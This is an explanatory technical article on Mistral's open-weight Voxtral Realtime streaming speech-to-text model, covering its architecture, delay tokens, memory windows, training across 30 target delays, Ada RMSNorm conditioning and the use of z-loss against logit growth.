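# Voxtral Realtime: Mistral's open-weight model for live speech transcription

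## What is Voxtral Realtime, and what problem does it solve?

Voxtral Realtime is a speech recognition model that transcribes speech while the speaker is still talking. Mistral AI, a company based in Paris, released it on 4 February 2026 with Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, which transcribes recordings. Together they are called Voxtral Transcribe 2. According to Mistral AI's announcement, *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026), only Voxtral Realtime has open weights, so anyone can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence and run it on their own machines. Customers use V2 by sending audio to Mistral's servers through a paid API, or they arrange a private installation.

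Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in 2023, according to VentureBeat. The company was still fairly new to speech when it released its February 2026 models, including Voxtral Realtime. Its first Voxtral models had come out in July 2025. Mistral designed those mainly for chat, so a user could give them a recording and ask what was in it. The newer models only transcribe, and they cover 13 languages, up from nine.

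The software developer Simon Willison tried the live demonstration on release day and described it in his blog post *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026). He spoke quickly and used jargon such as "Django" and "WebAssembly", and the right words appeared within moments. One person's trial on one day is weak evidence about accuracy, but it gives a fair picture of how the product is supposed to feel.

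### Names, size and languages

The model goes by three names. Mistral researchers Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues (2026) call it Voxtral Realtime in their paper of the same name. On Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, it is Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602. API customers request it as voxtral-mini-transcribe-realtime-2602, according to Mistral AI's documentation page *Realtime*. The "2602" in the last two names stands for February 2026. The API name is close to "Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2", a different model with different features.

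"4B" is rounded from 4.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with its input. The encoder, which processes the sound, has about 970 million of them, and the decoder, which writes the text, has 3.4 billion. A component with 25 million parameters connects the two.

The 13 languages are Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. V2 covers the same list.

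### Open weights, tokens and word error rate

"Weights" is another word for parameters, and a model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download them. Anyone with the weights can run the model without Mistral's servers and adapt it by further training. Rebuilding it from scratch would require the training data, which Liu and colleagues describe only as a large-scale dataset in 13 languages. People often call such models "open source", which is correct for the licence but misleading about other parts of the model, such as its training data.

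The decoder writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word usually takes one token, while a rare one such as "WebAssembly" may take several. Voxtral Realtime adds each new token to the end of the transcript and does not go back to correct an earlier word when later audio shows that it was wrong.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, or WER. A tester compares the model's text with a correct transcript and counts the wrong words, the missing words and the added words:

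WER = (wrong + missing + added) / number of words actually spoken

Suppose a receptionist says "the nurse will call you back on Tuesday at ten", and the model transcribes this as "the nurse will call back on Thursday at about ten". One word is missing ("you"), one is wrong ("Thursday") and one is extra ("about"). Three errors over ten spoken words give a WER of 30%. Testers normally standardise both texts first, so that "10" and "ten" count as the same word.

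A lower word error rate is better, but the measure gives the lost "you" the same weight as the wrong day, although only the wrong day will make a patient miss a call. Added words count as errors, so a model that produces a lot of text during silence can score above 100%. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so Liu and colleagues report a character error rate for them. Differences between rates are best given in percentage points. A rise from 6% to 8% is two points, but it also means a third more errors.

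### Why live transcription is hard

An offline model starts transcribing only once it has the whole recording or a long piece of it. Whisper, an OpenAI model that Liu and colleagues call the most widely adopted offline system, works on fixed 30-second windows. Its encoder uses bidirectional attention, so its representation of each moment draws on the sound both before and after it.

Identifying a word often requires hearing what comes after it. "I'd like to" and "I'd like two" sound the same until the speaker adds "cancel" or "tickets", and "four" may turn out to be the start of "fourteen". This isn't a problem when transcribing a recording, because the rest of the sentence is already in the file.

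A streaming model outputs text while the audio is still arriving, so it has to transcribe speech before all of the audio is available. The easiest way to get live text is to feed an offline model short chunks of audio. Liu and colleagues describe this as a common approach and cite a 2023 system by Macháček, Dabre and Bojar that turned Whisper into a live transcriber.

In its simplest form, the method records a one-second chunk of sound, passes it to Whisper, prints the result and starts on the next chunk. But Whisper learned to transcribe with far more surrounding sound. A word near the end of a chunk has almost no sound after it, and a word that falls across a cut is split into two parts that may not resemble any word.

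Both problems get worse as the chunks shrink. In a full 30-second window, the model has an average of 15 seconds of later audio to draw on for each moment; in a one-second chunk, it has half a second. If a word lasts 0.3 seconds, cutting the audio every ten seconds splits about 3% of words, cutting it every second splits 30%, and cutting it every half second splits 60%. These are not error rates, because the model still gets some split words right. Longer chunks improve accuracy but are too slow for live transcription, since the first word of a ten-second chunk has to wait ten seconds before the model starts processing it.

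Developers can reduce the damage by overlapping the chunks, or by transcribing the last several seconds again at every step and holding back each word until two successive runs agree on it. This recovers some of the later sound but requires repeated computation and a longer wait.

Liu and colleagues describe the underlying fault of chunking as a mismatch between training and use. They say chunking works well at moderate delays but often loses accuracy at short delays and on audio unlike the training data. Their reasoning is simple and sound, given how the encoder works.

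However, their paper does not measure how much accuracy Whisper loses at a given chunk length. The Whisper scores in it come from ordinary offline use.

The alternative is to train a model for live use from the beginning. Such a model learns to write each word from past audio and a short stretch of what follows. This requires training data that marks when each word was spoken, and a design that can process audio as it arrives. The wait then becomes a setting, which in Voxtral Realtime is called the target delay. It is the time that must pass after a word ends before the model may start writing it.

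Researchers have worked on neural transducers, one kind of streaming recogniser, since 2012. Voxtral Realtime follows Delayed Streams Modeling, a 2025 design by other researchers. According to Liu and colleagues, that earlier system came near offline accuracy only at long delays, and its released models handle just English and French. Mistral aimed for offline-level accuracy in many languages with less than a second of delay, and the paper reports results close to Whisper's at 480 milliseconds.

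Training for live use removes the mismatch, but the model still lacks the context that later words would provide. If the delay runs out before the speaker reaches "cancel" or "tickets", the model must choose between "to" and "two" using only the audio received so far. A longer delay therefore generally improves accuracy, even in a model built for streaming.

Giving up later audio to get the text sooner is worthwhile when someone needs the text right away. Captions at a live event are of little use if they trail far behind the speaker, and a voice assistant cannot answer until it has the question. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science operations, gave VentureBeat the example of a support line where the status of an order appears on the operator's screen before the customer has finished complaining. There is no reason to give up the later audio when transcribing an interview that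 someone will read the next day.

### Which features belong to which model

The two models differ in features as well as timing. Mistral AI's *Speech Transcription*, the documentation overview for this generation, lists each model's features separately, and the pages on the individual services give the details.

| | Voxtral Realtime | Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Live audio stream | Recordings of up to 3 hours |
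| Adjustable delay | Yes | Not applicable |
| Diarization (labelling who said what) | No | Yes |
| Context biasing (favouring listed names and terms) | Not listed | Up to 100 words or phrases |
| Timestamps | Not listed | For each segment or word |
| Languages | 13 | 13 |
| Open weights | Yes | No |

The evidence that Realtime lacks diarization is stronger than the evidence that it lacks context biasing and timestamps. Mistral states in its instructions for Realtime that the service is not compatible with the setting that turns on speaker labels. It makes no such statement about context biasing or timestamps, but both are among the settings in Mistral AI's *Offline Transcription*, which covers V2, and neither is in the feature list for Realtime. The sample programs for Realtime set the audio format, the model name and, optionally, the target delay, then print text as it arrives. A buyer should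 assume that Realtime lacks all three features.

The reseller Opper, in *Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime*, wrongly credits the model with diarization, context biasing and word-level timestamps. It also wrongly gives the model a word error rate of 1–2% at low delays. Mistral's announcement put Realtime "within 1-2% word error rate" at a delay of 480 milliseconds, in a passage comparing it with V2, so the figure makes sense only as a gap between the two models. Liu and colleagues report an average word error rate of 8.72% at that delay, on a test in all 13 languages.

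Mistral's announcement is partly responsible for the confusion. Its opening makes clear that the three features belong to V2, but a list of uses further down mixes the two models together. There, Mistral promises speaker labels alongside real-time call transcription and recommends context biasing for live subtitles, so a reader who skipped to the list could easily conclude that Realtime supports both features.

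When two people talk at once, V2 typically transcribes only one of them. Mistral has optimised context biasing for English and calls support for other languages experimental.

The split between the models matters most when a job needs both live text and one of the features Realtime lacks. A team that wants captions during a meeting and a transcript with speaker labels afterwards could run Realtime during the meeting, then pass the recording to an offline model. To get speaker labels live, the team would need to run a separate diarization tool alongside Realtime and match its labels to the text. Specialised vocabulary is a little easier to handle because the open weights allow a developer to train the model further on recordings that contain the terms, though that is far more work than typing a list of a hundred words. Mistral kept much the same division in the Voxtral 3 family of October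 2026. Mistral AI's *Voice* lists speaker labels and custom vocabulary under transcription of recorded files, and turn detection under the live model.

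## How does the model turn sound into text while someone is still speaking?

For each 80 milliseconds of sound it receives, Voxtral Realtime outputs exactly one token, which is either a piece of text or a marker. Ten seconds of audio always produce 125 tokens, however much the speaker says, and most of them are markers that mean "wait".

The sound goes through several conversions before it reaches the decoder, the part that produces text. Liu and colleagues give the dimensions in *Voxtral Realtime*:

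| Stage | Output | How often | Output for 80 ms of sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone signal | One number | 16,000 times a second | 1,280 numbers |
| Spectrogram | Loudness in 128 frequency bands | Every 10 ms | 8 slices |
| Encoder (32 layers, 970 million parameters) | A vector of 1,280 numbers | Every 20 ms | 4 vectors |
| Adapter (25 million parameters) | A vector of 3,072 numbers | Every 80 ms | 1 vector |
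| Decoder (26 layers, 3.4 billion parameters) | One token | Every 80 ms | 1 token |

### From sound wave to vectors

Each number in the microphone signal is a measurement of air pressure at one instant. Speech is hard to recognise in that form, so the software first computes a spectrogram, which shows how loud the sound is at each pitch. The spectrogram uses narrow bands for low pitches and wider ones for high pitches, roughly as human hearing does. An "s" shows up as energy in the high bands, and an "oo" as energy in the low ones.

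Whisper scales its spectrogram by the loudest value in the audio. A live system can't do this because the loudest sound may not have happened yet. *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602 GGUF*, acceldium's conversion of the model for other software, documents that Voxtral Realtime uses a fixed maximum instead.

The encoder turns the slices into vectors, which are lists of numbers that each describe the sound at one moment, using the surrounding sound as context. Two small filters first combine neighbouring slices and halve the rate, from one every 10 milliseconds to one every 20. They use only slices that have already arrived, so the software keeps the last four in a buffer. The 32 layers then refine the result.

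Next, the adapter joins four vectors end to end into one of 5,120 numbers and compresses it to 3,072, the width the decoder expects. The programmer antirez, in *Voxtral Realtime 4B Pure C Implementation*, describes the adapter as two layers, one with 5,120 by 3,072 weights and one with 3,072 by 3,072. Together they have 25 million weights, which matches the paper's figure.

The merging greatly reduces computation because the decoder, by far the largest part of the model, runs 12.5 times a second instead of 50. It also makes the timing coarser, since text can appear only at multiples of 80 milliseconds.

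### Why the encoder uses only past sound

In attention, a layer updates the vector for one moment of audio by mixing in the vectors for other moments, each with its own weight. The vector for a vowel can then also carry information about the consonant before it. Causal attention can use only the present moment and earlier ones, while bidirectional attention can also use later ones.

Causal attention makes the encoder's result for each moment final as soon as the sound for that moment arrives. With bidirectional attention, every new slice of sound could change all the earlier vectors, so none would be final until the recording ended. Engineers from Mistral and Meta explain this difference in a post they wrote with the team behind vLLM, the open-source server software that Mistral recommends for the model.

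Whisper's bidirectional encoder has 640 million parameters. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) describes how the encoder turns a 30-second window into 1,500 vectors before the decoder writes its first word. Whisper and Voxtral Realtime both use one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, but Whisper's vectors can also use later sound.

The two encoders also handle position differently. Whisper labels each vector with its place in the 30-second window and has no labels for later positions. Voxtral Realtime uses rotary position embeddings, which encode how far apart two moments are. A two-second gap is encoded the same way in the first minute as in the fortieth, so the method suits a stream with no fixed end.

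Mistral trained its encoder from scratch, though it could have adapted an existing one. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* adds a causal mask to Whisper's encoder. The mask sets the weight of all later sound to zero.

In Voxtral Realtime, the decoder partly makes up for the causal encoder's lack of access to later sound. It waits for the target delay, so it receives the vectors for the next few frames before it starts producing text. This wait is the model's only access to later sound, so the encoder does the same work at every delay setting. Only the decoder changes with the user's chosen delay, through a small adjustment in each of its layers.

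### How the decoder combines sound and text

The decoder began as Ministral 3B, a Mistral text model that predicts the next token from the text so far. To transcribe speech, it also needs the sound as input. A common solution is to place all the sound vectors before the text, but then the model cannot start transcribing until the recording is complete.

Voxtral Realtime adds the two together instead. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector of 3,072 numbers, the same length as the adapter's output, so the software can sum them number by number:

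decoder input at step t = sound vector for step t + vector of the token output at step t − 1

For example, if each vector had three numbers, adding the sound vector (0.2, −0.5, 1.0) to the token vector (0.4, 0.1, −0.3) would give the input (0.6, −0.4, 0.7). The decoder uses this sum and those from earlier steps to compute a probability for each of the 131,072 tokens in its vocabulary. The software normally picks the most likely token and adds its vector to the next sound vector.

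Training pushes the weights towards an arrangement in which the decoder can use both sound and text after their vectors are added together. In general, a sum can't be separated into the original vectors, but 3,072 numbers leave plenty of room for sound and text to occupy different directions.

Addition also keeps sound and text aligned in time. Each step takes up one position in the decoder's input, whatever the speaker is doing, and new sound can keep arriving indefinitely.

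Because each output becomes part of the next input, the decoder can use the text so far as well as the sound. After "I'd like a cup of", a muffled "tea" is easier to identify. But a wrong word also stays in the decoder's input and can influence the words after it.

### How the model waits and when it writes

The decoder produces 12.5 tokens a second, but a person speaks only two or three words in that time. Two special tokens fill the gaps and control the timing. The padding token, [P], means there is nothing to write at this step because nobody is speaking, a word is unfinished, or the target delay has not run out. The word-boundary token, [W], signals that text is about to start. The software removes both before it shows the transcript.

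At every step, the decoder predicts [P], [W] or an ordinary text token, so the same prediction determines both the text and its timing. No separate program detects speech and controls when the decoder writes.

In training, [W] comes after the word has ended and the target delay has passed. Zheng (2026), in *Look Less, Hear Better*, a study that trains the model further, gives a formula for the first step of a word's text. Applied to [W], it is:

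step of [W] = (time at which the word ends ÷ 80 ms, rounded up) + (target delay ÷ 80 ms)

Suppose a caller says "call back", and the target delay is 160 milliseconds, or two steps. "Call" ends 230 milliseconds after the stream begins, and "back" ends at 540 milliseconds. For "call", 230 ÷ 80 rounds up to 3, and adding 2 gives step 5. For "back", 540 ÷ 80 rounds up to 7, which gives step 9. If each word is a single token, the decoder should output this:

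| Step | Sound received so far | Situation | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 ms | The caller is saying "call" | [P] |
| 2 | 160 ms | The caller is saying "call" | [P] |
| 3 | 240 ms | "Call" has just ended | [P] |
| 4 | 320 ms | One step of delay has passed; "back" is under way | [P] |
| 5 | 400 ms | The delay for "call" is over | [W] |
| 6 | 480 ms | "Back" is still under way | call |
| 7 | 560 ms | "Back" has just ended | [P] |
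| 8 | 640 ms | One step of delay has passed | [P] |
| 9 | 720 ms | The delay for "back" is over | [W] |
| 10 | 800 ms | The caller is silent | back |
| 11 | 880 ms | The caller is silent | [P] |

At step 6 the decoder writes "call" while the encoder is processing the sound of "back". The word appears 250 milliseconds after the caller finished saying it, 90 more than the target delay of 160. Rounding up to a full step accounts for 10 of those 90 milliseconds, and [W] accounts for the other 80.

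Longer words can take longer to write because each token needs its own step. If the caller had said "WebAssembly" instead of "call", and the vocabulary splits it into "Web", "As" and "sembly", the model would write [W] at step 5 and the three tokens at steps 6, 7 and 8. The word would be complete at 640 milliseconds, 240 milliseconds after [W]. A five-token word would be complete 400 milliseconds after [W].

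The table shows the schedule that training aims for, but the real model produces text later. At the 80-millisecond setting, the text of a one-token word is scheduled to appear about 0.2 seconds after the word ends. Zheng measured a median delay of 0.77 seconds for words of all lengths.

#### Words that come close together

When two words share the same starting step, the decoder outputs only one [W] for both. If "in" ends at 410 milliseconds and "a" at 470, both round up to step 6, and the output is [W], "in", "a". Liu and colleagues tested putting a [W] before every word in three languages, and the model learned much more slowly and made more errors. They attribute this to the decoder's earlier training as a text model, since ordinary text has no markers between words.

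The size of that effect is a little surprising, because few pairs of words end within the same 80 milliseconds. The rule may also cover words that become due while the decoder is still writing the previous word, but the paper does not specify this.

Producing one token per step also limits how fast the model can produce text. *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller recogniser with the same 80-millisecond steps, or 12.5 a second. It produced no text at 67% of steps in English audiobooks and 75% in spontaneous Japanese. The English figure leaves about four text tokens a second. Voxtral Realtime also produces [W], which the smaller recogniser lacked, and at 160 words a minute this would take up to 2.7 more steps a second, for a total of just under seven. A speaker would have to talk nearly twice as fast before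 the decoder ran out of steps, although rare names and languages that need more tokens per word reduce the margin.

The [W] marker may be unnecessary. When Takagi and colleagues removed it from their recogniser, the character error rate in Japanese fell from 7.27% to 6.60%, and the word error rate in English rose only from 6.52% to 6.61%. Dropping it would save one step, or 80 milliseconds, at the start of each word. Their model was much smaller than Voxtral Realtime and was trained on far less speech, so the result may not carry over.

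#### The beginning and end of a stream

When a session starts, the decoder has no earlier steps to draw on, so the software first gives it 32 frames (2.56 seconds) of artificial silence, paired with [P] tokens. This does not delay the text, because the software can process the silence all at once before anyone speaks.

Liu and colleagues report that, at a delay of 480 milliseconds, the silent padding cut the word error rate on long English recordings from 10.98% to 7.73%. On the multilingual FLEURS test the gain was much smaller, from 9.06% to 8.72%. They suspect that the extra positions let the attention layers put excess weight where it does no harm, as other researchers have found in text models, but they did not test this. Custom software that omits the padding could make the model much less accurate on long audio.

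When the speaker stops, the model has not yet output the last words, because its text lags behind the sound and the decoder advances only when it receives more audio. The software therefore has to add silence to the end of the stream. acceldium's version adds at least 17 frames, or 1.36 seconds, which a fast enough computer can process in less time than that.

### What the model keeps in memory

Attention uses the results of earlier steps, so each layer stores some numbers for every position it has processed. If the model kept all of them, the decoder alone would hold numbers for 135,000 positions after a three-hour meeting. Memory use would keep growing, and so would the work at each step, because every new position would use all the earlier ones.

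A sliding window prevents this. Each layer uses only a fixed number of the most recent positions, and the software can discard anything older:

- In the encoder, the window is 750 frames of 20 milliseconds, or 15 seconds.
- In the decoder, it is 8,192 tokens of 80 milliseconds, or 655 seconds, which is just under 11 minutes.

Once the windows are full, each new position replaces the oldest one, so the store is the same size after three hours as it was after 11 minutes.

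The 15-second window is long enough to identify speech sounds and adapt to a voice or a noisy room. The decoder's 11-minute window covers both the sound vectors and the text, so it can help with topic, vocabulary and spelling. If a speaker introduces a colleague called "Siobhan" in the second minute, the decoder can still use that spelling in the tenth. By the twentieth minute, it no longer has direct access to that spelling and may write the name differently, though the earlier text stays on the user's screen.

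The encoder can still receive some information from before its 15-second window. A vector from 14 seconds ago is inside the window, and it already contains a mix of the sound from the 15 seconds before it. Each layer extends this reach by another 15 seconds, so over 32 layers traces of a sound could in principle last for eight minutes. Liu and colleagues do not measure how much of this older information the model uses.

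The design therefore does not limit the length of a stream, but the software that runs it may. vLLM's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602*, a guide to running the model, lists a context of 131,072 tokens. At one token per step, that covers just under three hours of audio.

### Where the design came from

The basic method is Delayed Streams Modeling (DSM), from the French research laboratory Kyutai. Kyutai first used the idea in Moshi, a model for spoken conversation, and then in speech recognisers. Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) describe its general form in *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling*. Sound and text run side by side as two streams with the same frame rate, and the text lags behind the sound by a chosen delay. Delaying the sound instead lets the same method synthesise speech.

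Mistral kept most of the design of Kyutai's speech recogniser but changed several parts. Both models run at 12.5 frames a second, add the sound and text vectors together, and output one token per frame, with one special token for waiting and another for the start of a word. Both can also work at different delays.

The most important change is in how sound enters the model. Kyutai uses Mimi, an audio compression system that replaces each frame with up to 32 codes, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. This is convenient for a model that also generates sound, but it forces a continuous signal into a fixed set of values. Voxtral Realtime does not generate sound, and its encoder, trained only for transcription, passes on continuous vectors. Mistral does not report a test that changes only this part, so it is unclear how much it contributes to the model's accuracy.

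Mistral also measures the delay from the end of a word, whereas Kyutai measures it from the start. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, Kyutai's recogniser gets only 200 milliseconds of sound after a 300-millisecond word. If the word lasts 700 milliseconds, the recogniser must output the start-of-word marker before the speaker has finished the word. The same stated delay therefore gives Voxtral Realtime more sound to work with. This affects the comparison in Mistral's paper between Kyutai's smaller model at 500 milliseconds and Voxtral Realtime at 480.

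The other changes are in the decoder. Kyutai's recogniser places its marker before every word, whereas Mistral's places one before each group of words that share a step. Kyutai's English model has a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens, compared with 131,072 in Voxtral Realtime, whose vocabulary comes from a multilingual text model.

Kyutai also uses the word marker to calculate when each word began, by subtracting the delay from the marker's time. The result is accurate to one frame. Voxtral Realtime doesn't provide timestamps, but a developer with its weights could try the same calculation. It would give the end of each word instead of the start, and the developer would first have to correct for the lag that Zheng measured.

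### How this differs from a transducer

The older neural transducer also either writes or waits. It has an encoder for the sound, a second network for the text so far, and a third that combines the two and outputs either a token or a "blank". The transducer stays on the same frame until it outputs a blank, then moves on to the next. It can therefore output a five-token word on a single frame, while Voxtral Realtime needs five steps.

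A blank also leaves no trace in the text network, which receives only real tokens. Voxtral Realtime feeds every [P] back into the decoder.

Another advantage of transducers is that they can be trained with only a recording and its transcript, because the training method considers every possible way of aligning the two. Training DSM also requires the timing of each word, which Zeghidour and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation because few carefully checked transcripts include it.

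In return, DSM gives every stream the same work at the same moment, because it produces one token per frame. A transducer's next operation depends on its last output, so a server handling many speakers has to keep track of streams that need different operations. Zeghidour and colleagues report that a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, could transcribe 400 live streams at once with their recogniser. DSM also lets a developer start from an ordinary text model, as Mistral did, with few changes to its structure.

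In some transducers, the encoder uses sound that comes after the frame it is processing. One configuration in *Transformer Transducer* (2020) lets each of 20 layers use two later frames, which add up to a delay of 1.2 seconds. Changing the delay in such a model means changing how the encoder computes its vectors. In Voxtral Realtime, only the decoder's timing changes.

DSM is not clearly more accurate than a transducer. In its own tests, Kyutai compared its DSM recogniser, at a delay of 2.5 seconds, with a live version of Parakeet, a transducer from Nvidia. On short English recordings, Kyutai's model had an average word error rate of 6.4%, against 7.0% for Parakeet. On long recordings, Parakeet had the slightly lower rate, 7.8% against 7.9%, with 0.6 billion parameters to the Kyutai model's 2.6 billion.

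The two approaches can also be combined. Takagi and colleagues removed the waiting token from the vocabulary and gave their recogniser a separate output for whether to wait or write, as in some transducers. They also stopped feeding the waiting token back into the recogniser. Compared with the version that had only its word marker removed, the error rate fell from 6.61% to 6.17% in English and from 6.60% to 6.45% in Japanese. The recogniser was barely faster, because it still processed every frame through all the encoder and decoder layers, even when it wrote nothing.

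## How was it trained, and how can one model work at many delays?

Mistral trained Voxtral Realtime on recordings with a transcript and a time for every word. From these it built, for each recording, the list of tokens that the decoder should output, one for every 80 milliseconds of sound. The target delay sets how late each word appears in that list. Mistral varied the delay throughout training and gave its value to the decoder as an extra input, so a single set of weights works at every setting.

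### From word times to training targets

In the "call back" example, changing the target delay moves every [W], the marker that text is about to start, by the same number of steps:

| Target delay | Delay in steps | Step of [W] for "call" | Step of [W] for "back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 160 ms | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 480 ms | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 2,400 ms | 30 | 33 | 37 |

The two markers are four steps apart in every row, so one set of word times is enough to build the targets for all delays.

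Training then works much as it does for a text model. At each step, the decoder receives the audio and the correct tokens from earlier steps, and training adjusts the weights to make the target token more likely. The target can be a piece of text, [W] or the waiting token [P].

Few checked transcripts include word times, so developers often produce them by forced alignment, in which software uses a recording and its transcript to work out when the speaker said each word. Zheng used such an aligner. Zeghidour and colleagues took both the words and the times for most of their data from a version of Whisper that adds timestamps. Mistral's researchers do not name the source of their word times in *Voxtral Realtime*. They write that the model learns the alignment "without relying on forced alignments", which is correct for the finished model but easy to misread, since the training targets still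 required a time for every word.

Errors in those times should do the most harm at short delays. If an aligner places the end of a word 80 milliseconds too early, the error removes all of an 80-millisecond delay but only a thirtieth of a 2,400-millisecond delay. Mistral has not published a measurement of this effect.

When Zheng repeated this kind of training on the released weights, the model learned to finish too early and leave words out if the target stopped right after the last word. Zheng therefore put six waiting tokens, or 480 milliseconds, between the last word and the token that ends the transcript.

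### Thirty delays in one model

During training, Mistral drew the delay at random from 30 equally likely values, from 80 to 2,400 milliseconds in steps of 80. The average was 1,240 milliseconds. Only a fifth of the draws were at 480 milliseconds or below, the range that matters most for a voice assistant. Liu and colleagues do not report trying a mix with more short delays.

The decoder needs the delay as an input because the correct output for the same sound depends on it. At step 5 of the example, the right token is "call" with a delay of 80 milliseconds, [W] with 160 and [P] with 480. Later in a stream, the decoder could perhaps infer the delay from how far its earlier text lagged behind the sound, but before the first word there is no earlier text to use.

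Kyutai's results suggest that one model can handle many delays without being less accurate at each than a specialist. Zeghidour and colleagues trained one English recogniser on random delays between 0.25 and 4 seconds, and others on a single fixed delay each. The adjustable model made fewer errors than the fixed ones, possibly because most of the work, such as identifying sounds and words, is the same at every delay. Mistral has not published a similar comparison, so the evidence that this holds for Voxtral Realtime, which has to serve 30 delays, is indirect.

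There is better evidence that the released model follows the setting. Zheng measured the median time between the end of a word and the output of its last token:

| Target delay | Measured median delay |
|---|---|
| 80 ms | 0.77 s |
| 240 ms | 0.93 s |
| 480 ms | 1.17 s |
| 960 ms | 1.65 s |

The measured delay is about 0.69 seconds longer than the setting in every row. Raising the setting by 240 milliseconds therefore raises the real delay by 240 milliseconds, which matches the training targets.

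Users can select only 16 of the 30 delays used in training. According to the model card, the delay can be 2,400 milliseconds or any multiple of 80 from 80 to 1,200.

### How the delay reaches the decoder

Each of the decoder's 26 layers has two parts. The attention part mixes in information from earlier steps, and the feed-forward part then processes the vector for each step on its own. The delay enters only the feed-forward part, through adaptive RMS normalisation (Ada RMSNorm):

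y = h + FFN(RMSNorm(h) ⊙ (1 + g(τ)))

- h is the vector of 3,072 numbers for the current step, after the attention part.
- RMSNorm(h) is that vector at a standard size. The software divides each number by the root mean square of all 3,072, then multiplies it by a learned weight.
- τ (tau) is the target delay.
- g(τ) is another vector of 3,072 numbers, which the layer computes from the delay.
- ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number.
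- FFN is the feed-forward network.
- y is the layer's output, which goes to the next layer.

Suppose a vector has three numbers, h = (2, −2, 2), and the learned weights in RMSNorm are all 1. The root mean square is 2, so RMSNorm gives (1, −1, 1). If g(τ) is (0.5, 0, −0.2) at the chosen delay, the layer multiplies this result by 1 + g(τ) = (1.5, 1, 0.8), and the feed-forward network receives (1.5, −1, 0.8). Another delay would scale the numbers differently. If g(τ) were zero everywhere, the layer would work as it does in an ordinary text model.

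Liu and colleagues describe this as additive conditioning, although in the formula the delay scales the vector. The attention part does not take the delay as an input, but from the second layer on it works with vectors that the delay has already changed.

To compute g(τ), the software first turns the delay into 3,072 numbers using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. A small network then compresses these to 32 numbers and expands them back to 3,072. The conversion that acceldium published on Hugging Face shows that each layer has its own network of this kind, with one matrix for each of the two operations. The number of extra parameters follows:

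- For one layer: 3,072 × 32 + 32 × 3,072 = 196,608
- For 26 layers: 26 × 196,608 = 5,111,808

This matches the 5 million in Mistral's paper and is about 0.1% of the whole model. A single full-width matrix (3,072 × 3,072 weights) in each layer would have added 245 million. The narrow middle is probably sufficient because the network only has to convey one quantity.

The delay normally stays the same throughout a session, so software can compute 1 + g(τ) in advance. The version converted by acceldium stores only the result for a delay of 480 milliseconds. This saves a little computation, but anyone who wants a different delay has to convert the model again.

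Mistral compared Ada RMSNorm with two other ways of giving the decoder the delay. One, which Kyutai uses, turns the delay into a vector and adds it to the decoder's input, along with the sound and text vectors. The other puts a special token for the delay into the text. That token would drop out of the decoder's window after 11 minutes, so the software would have to keep repeating it.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with each method and tracked its word error rate on three languages from FLEURS, a test set of read sentences. The model with Ada RMSNorm learned faster and reached a lower error rate than the other two, which performed about equally well. The paper presents these results as training curves, without a table of final error rates, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gain. Takagi and colleagues later used Ada RMSNorm in their own recogniser but did not test it against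 the alternatives.

### Turning a text model into a speech recogniser

Voxtral Realtime's decoder began as Ministral-3-3B-Base-2512, according to the model's tags as listed in Tech for Dev's *Speech Recognition*. This is the base version of Ministral 3B, which has had no training in following instructions.

Mistral derived Ministral 3B from Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the company removed the layers and dimensions that seemed to matter least, then trained the smaller model to reproduce the probabilities that the larger one gives to each token. Repeating the process produced models with 14, 8 and finally 3 billion parameters. Voxtral Realtime's decoder could therefore already predict written text well, including in many of the languages it would transcribe, before it was trained on any audio.

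The encoder and the adapter, by contrast, started with random weights. Mistral dealt with this mismatch by training in two phases:

| | Encoder warm-up | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training | 5% | 95% |
| Parts that change | Encoder and adapter | Encoder, adapter and decoder |
| Learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.00006 |

A randomly initialized encoder produces vectors that carry no useful information about the speech. Because the decoder adds them to its text vectors, they also disturb the one input it has already learned to use. Training the decoder at this stage would change its weights in response to noise. Freezing it makes the encoder and adapter adjust to the decoder first. For the joint phase, the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, drops to about a seventh of its earlier value, which also helps preserve what the decoder has learned.

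The reasoning is sensible, but Liu and colleagues do not report a run without the warm-up, so the warm-up's benefit is unknown. Each update used 370 hours of audio, or 16.65 million decoder steps.

### When the text drowned out the sound

During training, the model increasingly relied on its own text and ignored the audio. This was a serious problem because such a model could write fluent sentences that the speaker never said. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the decoder's output scores.

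At every step, the decoder gives each token a score, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(score) over all tokens. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two tokens, scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 12 and 10. The ordinary training objective therefore does little to keep the scores at a particular level, and in Voxtral Realtime they kept growing.

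This would do less damage in many models, but Ministral 3B uses the same matrix of token vectors for the decoder's input and for calculating each token's score. As the scores grew, so did the text vectors, while the sound vectors shrank. The decoder's input is the sum of a text vector and a sound vector, so if the text vector is ten times as long, the sum is nearly all text. The decoder's first normalisation then scales the sum to a standard size, which leaves the sound with only a small share.

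Mistral's remedy was z-loss, a penalty that keeps log Z close to zero. It usually takes this form:

penalty = small constant × (log Z)²

Scores of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 12 and 10, but log Z is 2.1 for the first pair and 12.1 for the second, which makes the second pair's penalty more than 30 times as large. With the penalty, the lengths of the sound and text vectors stabilized.

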